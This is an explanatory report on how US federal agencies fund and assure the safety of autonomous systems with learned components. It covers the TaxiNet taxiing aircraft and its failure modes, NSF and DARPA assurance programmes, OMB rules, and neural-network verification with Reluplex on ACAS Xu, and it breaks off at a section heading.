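# Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems and Robots in US Federal AI Research

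## What is a federally funded autonomous system, and what does it mean to assure one?

An autonomous system is a machine that pursues a goal with little or no human supervision, in surroundings that its designers could not fully predict. Examples include self-flying aircraft, driverless vehicles and inspection robots. The federal government funds much of the US research behind these machines, and many of them now derive part of their behaviour from data instead of rules written by an engineer. To assure an autonomous system is to justify confidence, with evidence, that it meets its stated safety requirements in stated conditions. The agency that funds the research often does not decide whether the resulting system may be used, so the evidence has to convince people who had no part in producing it.

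The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025), explains why it funds work on assurance in *Assured Autonomy*, a summary of its programme on learned software. It argues that machines without reliable autonomy need so much attention from operators that most of the benefit is lost. But greater autonomy in unpredictable places increasingly depends on machine learning, and DARPA considers the common learning methods unpredictable and lacking the mathematics needed to support a guarantee.

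### Who pays, and for what

| Agency | What it typically pays for |
|---|---|
| DARPA | Programmes of a few years with a fixed goal, which companies and universities carry out, often up to a working prototype |
| Military laboratories (Army, Navy, Air Force) | Applied research closer to a service's own vehicles and aircraft, partly by the laboratories' own staff |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Grants to universities for basic research, software tools and the training of students |
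| NASA | Research on aeronautics and space robotics, and the facilities to test it |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Research that supports its own rules and approvals |
| Department of Energy | Robots for nuclear sites and hazardous materials, and research at the national laboratories |
| Department of Transportation | Research on automated road vehicles and traffic safety (the FAA is part of this department) |

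A single project often has several of these funders. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges support from four NSF grants, two DARPA programmes and Toyota, and two of its five authors worked at Boeing. The FAA's part is smaller and closer to its regulatory work. For example, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* cites a 2021 FAA technical report on neural-network landing guidance. Programme rules determine what each funder requires.

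### One project from grant to product

A project usually moves from a grant or contract to a prototype, then to trials on a test range and, if it succeeds, to a purchase. DARPA's Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) has gone through most of these stages. It began more than ten years ago with the aim of developing a removable kit that would let existing aircraft fly with a smaller crew or none. Sikorsky, a helicopter maker owned by Lockheed Martin, developed its MATRIX flight software under the programme. On 5 February 2022, a Black Hawk helicopter with this software flew for 30 minutes over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody aboard, according to DARPA's *ALIAS*.

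Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA's Autonomous Black Hawk Flies Logistics and Rescue Missions* (2022) describes an Army experiment at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. On three days in October 2022, a Black Hawk with no one aboard carried cargo and flew a rescue mission there. Besides test ranges, military sites can supply test pilots and special aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), for example, reports a week of flights on the X-62, an F-16 modified for testing autonomy software, in collaboration with the Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base. The flights had a human pilot in the loop.

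Up to this point DARPA was the customer, and Sikorsky flew its own helicopter. In October 2024 DARPA awarded the company $6 million to install the system on an experimental Army helicopter, according to Lockheed Martin's *DARPA Taps Sikorsky To Add Autonomy To U.S. Army-Owned Black Hawk Helicopter* (2024). Under an agreement that DARPA (2026) announced in March 2026, the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command took over the aircraft as a flying laboratory, and the Army became responsible for developing the technology further.

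The Army's announcement, DVIDS's *U.S. Army Takes Major Leap into Future of Aviation* (2026), described the technology as robust, reliable and ready for formal evaluation. The claim that it was ready for evaluation is better supported, because Army test pilots had yet to find out how the helicopter performs by itself in realistic missions. A fleet purchase is further off. In April 2026, a Sikorsky vice president expected the trials to inform how many Black Hawks the Army might refit or buy, according to Defense Daily's *Army's Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy To MV-75*. Aviation Week's *Sikorsky Outlines New Black Hawk Upgrade Plans* lists autonomy software among the upgrades the company presented in October 2026, without waiting for the Army to settle those numbers.

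Agencies track a project's progress from basic research to operational use with technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA devised. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principle; at level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment; and at level 9, the finished system has succeeded in real operations. The scale measures maturity, so a high level does not establish that a system is safe.

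DARPA and the Army describe MATRIX as automation and do not say that any of it was learned from data. A simpler machine is a better example of how learning affects the evidence.

### The taxiing aircraft

Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along the ground, for the Assured Autonomy programme. Researchers have used it as a shared test case ever since, most recently in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems (2026)*.

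A forward-facing camera on the right wing sends images to a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the network's outputs match known answers. The network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error (its distance left or right of the centreline) and heading error (the angle between its direction and the centreline). A steering law that engineers wrote by hand turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

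Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the equations. With $p$ for the cross-track error in metres and $\theta$ for the heading error, the steering angle is

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta .$$

The aircraft taxis at $v = 5$ metres per second and has $L = 5$ metres between its front and back wheels. In each time step $\Delta t$ its position and heading change as follows:

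$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi .$$

(The steering law makes physical sense only with angles in degrees. In radians, an offset of two metres would turn the nosewheel by 85 degrees.)

If an aircraft is 3 metres off the line and pointing straight ahead, the control law gives a steering angle of about −2.2 degrees, which turns the aircraft back towards the line at about 2.2 degrees per second. A second later the heading error is about −2.2 degrees, so the second term takes nearly 1 degree off the steering angle and eases the turn. Each movement also changes the next camera image, and therefore the next estimate and steering command. The controller, the machine and its surroundings together form the closed loop.

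The loop determines which of the network's errors matter. According to the equations, the aircraft stops drifting sideways only when it points straight ahead and the steering angle is zero. If the network misjudges the distance by a constant 2 metres, the aircraft therefore settles 2 metres from the line. A constant error of 2.5 degrees in the heading estimate holds it about 1.5 metres away (0.44 × 2.5 / 0.74 ≈ 1.5). Errors of the same size that alternate quickly between left and right would do much less harm, so the network's average accuracy is not enough to determine whether the aircraft is safe.

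Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times:

$$|p| \le 1.5 \text{ m}.$$

Fremont and colleagues also wanted to start the aircraft up to 8 metres off the line, where it immediately breaks this rule. For those runs, they required it to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay within that distance for the rest of the 30-second simulation. Katz and colleagues set two looser goals, that the aircraft stay on the runway and that it move towards the middle. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) treats the distance bound as a reliability requirement and uses the word "safety" only for not veering off the side of the runway. A claim that the taxiing system has been shown to be safe means little unless the reader knows which of these requirements was used.

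Which network they used also matters. Asaadi and colleagues studied one with around 100 layers and more than two million parameters, which takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing (2020)* describes a miniature network with three hidden layers and 32 units in all, which takes grey images of 8 by 16 pixels. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents (2025)*, the network picks one of five bands of distance and one of three bands of heading instead of estimating metres and degrees. A proof about the miniature network does not carry over to the larger ones.

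### How it goes wrong

Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 runs with random starting positions, weather and times of day. The aircraft met the 10-second requirement in 55.2% of them, and in 9.1% it left the runway altogether. They then went back to the failures and gave the steering law the true position in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft now met the requirement every time, so the fault lay entirely with the network. Their experiments and those of other teams point to several causes:

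- Shadows. Soon after noon the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture and moves across it through the afternoon. On cloudless afternoons performance swung widely, and the swings stopped when the researchers switched off the drawing of shadows in the simulator.
- Dim light. In the early morning the aircraft consistently failed to follow the line.
- Worn or missing markings. About 1,450 metres along, another runway crosses the first, and both the centreline and the edge markings are obscured. There the aircraft veered right off the runway. Tyre marks, which one might have expected to cause trouble too, had a negligible effect.
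- Wrong training data. Darren Cofer of the avionics company Collins Aerospace made this fault on purpose. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, took a network trained only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, as a stand-in for unsafe behaviour that a separate safety monitor would have to catch.
- Delay. The miniature version receives one image per second, and in that second the aircraft rolls 5 metres. With a heading error of 20 degrees and the wheels straight, it drifts 1.7 metres sideways before the next image arrives, which is more than the whole allowance.

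Fremont and colleagues call TaxiNet a simple prototype that was not meant to be deployed. Their images came from the X-Plane flight simulator, as did those of Katz and colleagues. Boeing (2025) describes tests of automatic taxiing on a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, at a NASA site in California, with the pilots largely hands-off. The company does not say that TaxiNet was involved.

### The vocabulary of assurance

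A learned component is any part of a system produced by machine learning, including perception. DARPA calls this a "learning-enabled component". TaxiNet's network is a learned component, but its steering law is not. A learned controller is learned software that itself chooses the machine's actions. In the miniature TaxiNet, the network's last layer and the steering law are both linear, so its designers merged the law into that layer. The resulting network maps an image directly to a rudder command, which makes it a learned controller even though it had no further training. Other learned controllers are trained by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper on world models includes one, a network that takes an estimated distance and a speed and outputs a command between 0 and 1.

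In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) call the single-network design end-to-end and the design with separate parts modular. They report that modular designs are more common in industry and government, and they prefer them for assurance because a person can tell what each part is responsible for. TaxiNet supports their preference, because Fremont and colleagues found the fault by swapping in the true position, which they could not have done with a single network.

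Operating conditions, which road standards call the "operational design domain", are the places, weather, speeds and tasks for which engineers design a system. Fremont and colleagues specified daylight from 6 am to 6 pm, six types of cloud, rain or no rain, and a start within 8 metres and 30 degrees of the centreline and in the first 2,000 metres of one runway. Night and snow are outside those conditions, so the 4,000 runs don't show how the system performs in either.

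Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Katz and colleagues did this when they proved that the miniature network keeps the aircraft on the runway for every image that a second, image-generating network can produce. Validation checks that the specification and the system fit the real use, since a system can pass verification and still be unsuitable for the airport. Here, that would mean checking whether the generated images cover what a wing camera records, and whether 1.5 metres is the right margin for a narrow taxiway.

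Certification is a formal finding by an authority, such as the FAA for civil aircraft, that a product meets the rules for its use. In the current civil process, as Collins Aerospace describes it, engineers completely specify the correct behaviour and verify it before operation. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, also requires confidence that the program does nothing beyond its intended function. An inspector can trace each line of ordinary code to a requirement, but Cofer objects that nothing in a neural network's code can be traced this way.

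An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a defined use. For the taxiing aircraft, the top claim might be that it will not leave the runway in the listed conditions. Below it would come the claim that the aircraft stays within 1.5 metres of the line, then claims about the accuracy of the network's estimates, and finally the test results. Asaadi and colleagues worked on the lower part of this argument, building a statistical model that predicts the network's error for a given image and the uncertainty of that prediction. The top claim also depends on using those predictions to estimate the probability that the aircraft crosses the 1.5-metre bound, a step they left for later work.

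All this evidence concerns a fixed network. TaxiNet's designers froze its parameters after training, so the same image always gives the same estimate. A component that kept learning in use would adjust its parameters as the aircraft taxied, so previous test results would apply to an earlier version of the network. DARPA notes that current assurance methods assume a deployed system does not learn, and its programme sought "continual assurance", in which monitoring and re-evaluation continue during operation. The FAA also distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use.

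A frozen component's environment keeps changing, and someone will eventually want to retrain the component. Fremont and colleagues had a retrained version that met the requirement in 82% of runs but still failed at the runway crossing. After they trained it further on extra images of the crossing, the share of runs that met the requirement fell to 73%.

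## What safety duties come with federal research money?

Fremont and colleagues broke no rule by publishing a network that still failed at the runway crossing, because a research grant pays for findings, including well-documented failures. The safety duties that come with federal money have three sources. An agency that invites proposals can ask applicants what they will show about safety. The terms of the award, and the people who run the airfield or test range, limit how a team carries out its work. White House rules on artificial intelligence apply when a federal agency develops, buys or uses a system for its own purposes.

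Compliance with one of these duties is easily mistaken for compliance with another. A range safety officer wants to know that nobody will get hurt in a particular test. A team can fully satisfy that officer and still know very little about how its machine would behave over a year of ordinary use.

### What NSF asked applicants to show

In 2023 NSF issued *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a solicitation (a public call for proposals) centred on safety evidence. Applicants had to state precisely what safety meant for the behaviour of the whole machine, as well as the accuracy of its learned component. Anyone claiming that a system met such a specification "must provide rigorous evidence, through analysis corroborated empirically and/or with mathematical proof".

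Every proposal needed four sections with fixed headings, and NSF returned it without review if one was missing:

- "Components" described the parts of the system and why they suited it.
- "Rationale" explained in plain language what end-to-end safety meant, either mathematically (with error bounds) or in terms of measurements, and why the system needed it.
- "Safety Plan" listed the assumptions about the environment and gave an automated or interactive technique for establishing how far the system had the safety property.
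- "Validation" set out how the team would check that technique through simulation, prototypes and work with an actual system, perhaps at reduced scale.

TaxiNet would fit this form well. The rationale would contain the 1.5-metre bound, the safety plan would list the daylight hours and cloud types, and the validation section would describe the simulated runs. The result looks much like the outline of an assurance case, except that reviewers judge the plan before the work begins and nobody outside the project has to accept the finished argument.

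NSF conceded that verifying a learned component for all possible inputs may be impossible, and it allowed teams to rely on systematically generated data from realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" conditions instead of proof. It excluded projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy. Defence against deliberate attack was also out of scope, so even after a fully successful project, a deployed system would still need that protection.

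NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and "Synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over four. Only the Synergy teams had to experiment on an actual learning-enabled system. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose causes include risks from advanced AI, and the foundation Good Ventures joined as private partners. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to research projects. The partners could observe the reviews and read reviewers' unattributed comments, but only NSF chose which projects to fund.

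In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more money and slightly more projects than it had planned. A Princeton team planned to build a supervisor that monitors robots such as self-driving cars and intervenes when needed. University of Virginia researchers proposed to stress-test driving software with rare but realistic scenarios and then harden it against the failures they found. The $20 million fund also supported work that had little to do with robots. Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked mainly on power systems, and a Harvard project concerned generative AI such as ChatGPT.

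Awards from the second round began in 2024. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* received $1,499,417, just under the $1.5 million Synergy ceiling. Another project, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, is listed on CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled machines, and runs from October 2024 to September 2027. It promises a framework for systems whose safety is ensured "with high levels of confidence", but its public abstract names no machine, safety requirement or operating conditions. Those details belong in the proposal, which NSF does not routinely publish, so outsiders can't easily tell how precise a funded team's safety specification was.

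The programme no longer accepts applications. Its last deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF's programme page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is marked "Archived". Existing awards continue, and their investigators met in Philadelphia in February 2025. The meeting was also a workshop intended to broaden the programme's scope to other themes in AI safety, according to Penn Engineering's ASSET Center (*NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*).

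### DARPA's Assured Autonomy

DARPA announced its own programme, Assured Autonomy, in 2017. It wanted software tools that engineers could use, and it organised the work around continual assurance, in which assurance given at design time is provisional because the machine and its surroundings will change.

For the taxiing aircraft, the design-time evidence would be the simulated runs in the listed conditions. Suppose the airport repaints the centreline at a different width. Under the older approach, the approval stands until somebody notices a problem. Continual assurance would require a monitor that detects unfamiliar images, and someone would have to decide whether the old evidence still applies. Continual assurance suits learned components, but it moves part of the burden of proof from the developer to the operator, who may have neither the training data nor the specialists.

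DARPA wanted a new scheme because, in its view, existing safety standards mostly assume a human operator and do not extend to advanced autonomy, where a machine's behaviour depends on its memory of what it has sensed. The agency also deliberately defined learning-enabled components broadly, so that the same tools would work for image classifiers, controllers trained by trial and error, and learned models of how a machine moves.

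To keep the research concrete, DARPA gave priority to test problems with military vehicles. TaxiNet was the aircraft problem, and other teams worked on ground vehicles and uncrewed submarines. The programme promised a set of public tools that would plug into engineers' existing design software. Its tools portal, Assured Autonomy, offers them to commercial and defence users. The programme also helped fund VerifAI, a tool that Fremont and colleagues used to analyse TaxiNet. Because an analysis of TaxiNet provides no evidence about a submarine, engineers have to apply such a tool again to each new machine.

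DARPA followed up in 2022 with Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, a program to combine learned components with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and logic that a person can inspect. DARPA chose a reconnaissance task for the demonstrations. A fully autonomous system has to build up a picture of a busy city district, including who is friendly and which routes are safe. DARPA hopes that a system made partly of explicit rules will be easier to assure than a purely learned one. Success at the reconnaissance task would not by itself show this, because a system can perform well in a demonstration and still be very hard to verify.

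### Do newer robotics programmes ask for safety evidence?

The Department of Energy's newest awards mention safety but do not make it a condition. *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation*, published on 8 October 2026, reports that the department chose four projects to automate experiments at its laboratories. The department expects the projects to produce "safety practices", along with open software, reusable robot skills, datasets and training materials. It lists five selection criteria, none of which is safety: reusable infrastructure, progress in learning-enabled autonomy, transfer between laboratories, integration with advanced computing, and a good fit with the other projects.

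Two of the projects could still yield good evidence. DART, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, aims to determine when a robot's autonomy is reliable and scientifically valid. Its team will build simulated environments designed to provoke errors, and a verified "failure atlas". Oak Ridge's project, TRACE, includes safety testing at several levels of realism and evaluations that others can rerun, whereas an ordinary robotics project often publishes a success rate and a video. Argonne's MAESTRO will have safety mechanisms, but it will also develop robots that improve through experience, which makes every earlier test result less certain. The department's summary of the fourth project, SPIRE at the SLAC laboratory in California, does not mention safety, although SPIRE is supposed to run autonomy in "consequential" operations at working facilities.

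An announcement is much shorter than the solicitation behind it, so the department may have asked applicants for more than this. Still, the emphasis clearly differs from that of NSF's programme, which required applicants to make a precise safety claim. The Department of Energy treats safety practices as one useful output among many.

Congress has shown even less interest in safety evidence for robots. A bipartisan House bill, the National Commission on Robotics Act, would create an 18-member commission under the Department of Commerce that would end 18 months after its final report. According to FedScoop's *House lawmakers lay groundwork to create robotics commission*, the members would recommend ways to keep a US technological advantage and to encourage investment and partnership with industry. One of the sponsors, Jay Obernolte, gave workforce, supply chains and competitiveness as the goals.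 The same article describes a Senate bill on the risks of robotics that would stop agencies from buying robots developed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea but would not address how often robots fail.

### What award terms and test sites demand

Once NSF makes an award, the proposal becomes part of the agreement, along with the award notice, the budget and NSF's general conditions. This gives the safety plan some force, because NSF holds researchers accountable for carrying out the activities they described. But the plan commits them only to doing the work, so if they find that the safety property does not hold, they meet their obligation by reporting that.

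The safety programme's special conditions required only an annual meeting of investigators and an acknowledgement of the private partners in publications. Grantees were also subject to a general federal policy on American products, which covered the source of a project's steel. They had no rule on how often their robots could fail.

Rules at the test site are stricter, and they apply whatever the research is about. FAA rules govern outdoor drone flights regardless of who pays for them. On a military range, the safety office decides where an uncrewed vehicle may go and often requires a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its own software. If volunteers take part, federal regulations known as the Common Rule generally require approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants. These boards examine research like the New Hampshire project, in which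 a robot learns from people's demonstrations how to help them live at home.

These precautions protect people during the research, but they sometimes limit what researchers learn. When a safety pilot, like the one on the X-62, takes over after the software makes a bad decision, everyone returns safely, but nobody sees how the flight would otherwise have ended. Similarly, clearing people from a test area means researchers don't see how the machine behaves around the pedestrians it would encounter in use. A long record of safe trials can therefore be due more to the precautions than to the controller.

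### When the White House rules apply

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for agencies' own AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum by OMB's director, applies them to AI "developed, used, or acquired by or on behalf of covered agencies". It exempts the use of AI "to carry out basic research or applied research", unless the purpose is "to develop particular AI applications for agency use".

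Research is largely exempt, depending on its purpose. Read literally, the clause concerns AI used as a tool for doing research. A university that studies a learned controller on a grant usually falls outside the rules simply because a grant supports a public purpose and does not buy anything for the government's own use. DARPA often pays through contracts, which brings its projects closer to being covered. However, the memorandum also excludes AI that is a component of a national security system, which exempts many military machines. Vought refers agencies to separate defence policies for those.

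A footnote creates another gap, because the legal definition of "agency" excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate. Contractors run all four laboratories behind the Department of Energy's robotics projects, so a laboratory's own experiments seem to fall outside the rules. The rules could still cover a robot that a laboratory develops for the department.

For systems the rules cover, the duties depend on whether the use is "high-impact", which includes AI whose output is a principal basis for actions with a significant effect on health and safety. Vought presumes that robots, vehicles and aircraft are high-impact if their movements could seriously injure people. For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system before deployment and complete an impact assessment. A reviewer from the same agency who took no part in development must examine the assessment, and a named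 person must sign to accept the risk. The duties that follow are monitoring, operator training, human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.

Pilot programmes are exempt from these practices on four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies it and the agency keeps a central record.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, when possible, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
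- The agency applies the ordinary practices anyway where that is practicable.

The chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements after the pilot stage, with a written risk assessment and an annual review. The table shows how these rules apply to the taxiing software.

| Who has the software, and why | What the White House rules require |
|---|---|
| A university studies it on an NSF grant | Normally nothing; the grant's own terms apply |
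| A civilian agency develops it for its own aircraft | The rules cover it, even while the work is still research |
| The agency tries it in a small, certified pilot | Safety practices only where practicable |
| The agency puts it into regular use | All the practices for high-impact AI, unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver |
| The Air Force builds it into a national security system | Nothing; military policy applies |
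| An airline buys it | Nothing; the airline needs FAA approval |

An agency that buys the software must also follow a companion memorandum on purchasing, which covers contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025. According to the OECD, this memorandum too excludes national security systems.

None of these practices includes an acceptable failure rate or a standard for how much testing is enough. In 2023, NSF asked a team building a prototype for a more exact statement of safety than OMB now asks of an agency putting a robot into service, although other safety laws may apply to the agency's robot.

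Most agencies must still disclose exempt pilots in their annual lists of AI uses. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB told agencies other than the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to include pilots and systems still in development. Research is harder to classify. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said the agency's actual use had not changed much, but it had started to include research and development. If NASA can reclassify about 400 entries with little change in what it does, the research exemption is not a reliable guide to which systems get safety checks.

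The rules remain in force. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was working out which hiring software counts as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

### Should early research carry assurance duties?

The main argument for starting early is that some evidence is easy to collect during development and very hard to reconstruct later. Recording where training images came from takes a few extra lines in a file, but five years later the student who collected them may have left. Early design decisions matter too. Boeing kept TaxiNet's network separate from its steering law from the start; otherwise, a later safety review could not have separated them without a redesign.

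The objection is strongest for basic research, which Vought defines as work without a specific application in mind. A safety claim must specify a use, a place and a set of conditions. A mathematician who studies how trial-and-error learning converges has none of these, so a safety plan for the project would have to make them up. Most prototypes, like TaxiNet, never become products, so a full assurance case for each would also waste money that could have paid for new research.

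Strict safety duties could also distort what researchers study. If a grant requires proof, researchers have good reason to pick systems small enough to prove safe. The miniature TaxiNet is much easier to prove things about than the larger versions, but an aircraft maker would care more about the larger ones. NSF is willing to accept tests in pessimistic conditions, which reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it.

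NSF's programme shows that university teams will accept a demanding safety plan in return for an average award of about $1 million. These teams had applied to study safety, so the programme does not show whether ordinary robotics grants could carry the same duty. It also cannot show whether early assurance saves money, because every project had to have a plan, which leaves no comparison group.

The two sides disagree more about full assurance cases than about records. There is a strong case for recording the training data, intended conditions and known failures even for a prototype that will probably never be developed further, because this takes little work and nobody knows in advance which prototypes will be. Formal proof and independent review can wait until someone proposes a definite use.

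### What happens to the evidence when an award ends

An NSF-funded investigator must submit a final report and a separate summary of outcomes for the public within 120 days of the grant's end. NSF posts the summary exactly as the investigator wrote it. By submitting the reports, the investigator certifies that they are accurate and complete, and no outside engineer has to check their safety claims. The administrative penalty for not reporting is a delay in further funding and in any pending proposals from the same investigators.

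The programme's first results are arriving about now. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, a first-round project that uses small-scale vehicles, ends on 30 November 2026, so its reports are due by the end of March 2027. Reports from the award that runs to September 2027 are due by late January 2028. By then the call for proposals will have been closed for four years, and no later round is planned for new teams to build on the results.

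NSF also required a data management plan, which helps if a later developer wants the raw results. But both datasets and verification tools need maintenance. Software that worked with one version of a machine-learning library may not run with the next, and by then the grant that paid the person who understood it has ended. DARPA's portal helps people find the tools, but keeping them working requires separate funding.

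Safety evidence lasts longest when someone takes over the machine along with the files. The Army took over the autonomous Black Hawk, so its test pilots can repeat an old flight and check whether the result still holds. Most university projects have no one to take over their machines. For them, the nearest substitute may be the Department of Energy's plan for evaluations that another laboratory can rerun, provided that laboratory has a similar robot and a reason to repeat someone else's experiment.

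## Can a learned controller be proved safe before it runs?

A mathematical proof about a learned controller is safety evidence that anyone with the network's parameters and the exact claim can recheck, without the original robot or its test site. Researchers have proved useful claims about small networks that steer aircraft, and the best software now proves some of them in seconds. Deciding what to prove is much harder when the network's input is a camera image.

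### What a proof about a network says

A proof about a neural network says that for every input in a stated set $X$, the output stays in a stated set $Y$:

$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in Y .$$

Here $f$ is the network. For a controller that receives the taxiing aircraft's position directly, $X$ might be every position between 2 and 3 metres right of the centreline, and $Y$ every steering angle that turns the aircraft back toward the centreline. Because $X$ contains infinitely many positions, tests can check only some of them, while a proof covers them all.

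Programs called verifiers search for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$. If a verifier finds one, the claim is false and engineers can examine the input. If it shows that none exists, the claim is true. Often it runs out of time before establishing either. A proof can also miss dangers if engineers define either set incorrectly. For example, it doesn't cover a dangerous situation they left out of $X$.

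### Bound propagation and case splitting

Most networks that verifiers handle alternate weighted sums with a simple function called a ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Apart from such functions, a network is ordinary linear arithmetic, which standard solvers handle easily, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. The ReLUs cause the trouble, and two are enough to show how. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

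$$y = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2).$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ is at most 3.

Bound propagation computes bounds on the network's values one layer at a time. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ both lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, each term lies between 0 and 2, so $y$ is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. No input gives 4, because the first term reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$ and the second only when $x_2 = -1$. Simple interval bounds do not account for the fact that both terms share the same $x_2$.

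Case splitting recovers it. Each ReLU is either active (its input is positive) or inactive, which gives four cases:

| $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | Formula for $y$ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| Positive | Negative | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| Negative | Positive | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

The formula is linear within each case, so its exact maximum is easy to find. In the top row, $x_2$ cancels out. The true maximum is 2, which proves the claim.

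Better bounds can prove this claim without a split, but interval bounds cannot. For any $z$ between −2 and 2, $\max(0, z)$ is at most $(z+2)/2$. Adding this bound for the two terms gives $y \le x_1 + 2$, which is at most 3. This bound is too loose to prove that $y$ is at most 2.5. Interval bounds can also prove the claim if the input region is cut in two. When $x_2$ is between 0 and 1, they give at most 2 for the first term and 1 for the second, so $y$ is at most 3, and the same holds for the other half by symmetry. The leading verifiers combine these ideas in a method called branch and bound, which starts with quick-to-compute bounds and splits only where they are too loose.

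Splitting gets slow because each ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 ReLUs can give $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Cutting up the inputs has a similar problem. Halving the range of each of 5 inputs makes 32 regions, but doing the same for 128 pixels makes about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. In practice, a verifier's speed depends on how many cases it can avoid checking.

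### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz (not Sydney Katz, who led the taxiing proof) and his team tested their verifier on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. A set of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

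Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. Six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total turn these into scores for five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advice with the lowest score is chosen. Previous certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation can't rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

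Reluplex extends a standard algorithm for linear problems. It temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output violate the ReLU function, tries to repair the mismatch, and splits into cases only after five repairs to the same ReLU. On the ACAS Xu networks, often only about a tenth of the ReLUs had to be split. The table gives some of the results, with the total computing time for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

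| Claim | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the "clear" score stays below a threshold | 45 | True for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear" is never the worst-scored advice | 36 | True for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear" (two versions) | 42 each | True for all | 11 hours |
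| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | True | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. The claim misstated what the system should do, and a verifier cannot detect that.

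Guy Katz and colleagues also warned that their program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, for speed. They checked and corrected the accumulated rounding error, but this did not guarantee that every "true" result had been proved.

### How far verifiers have come

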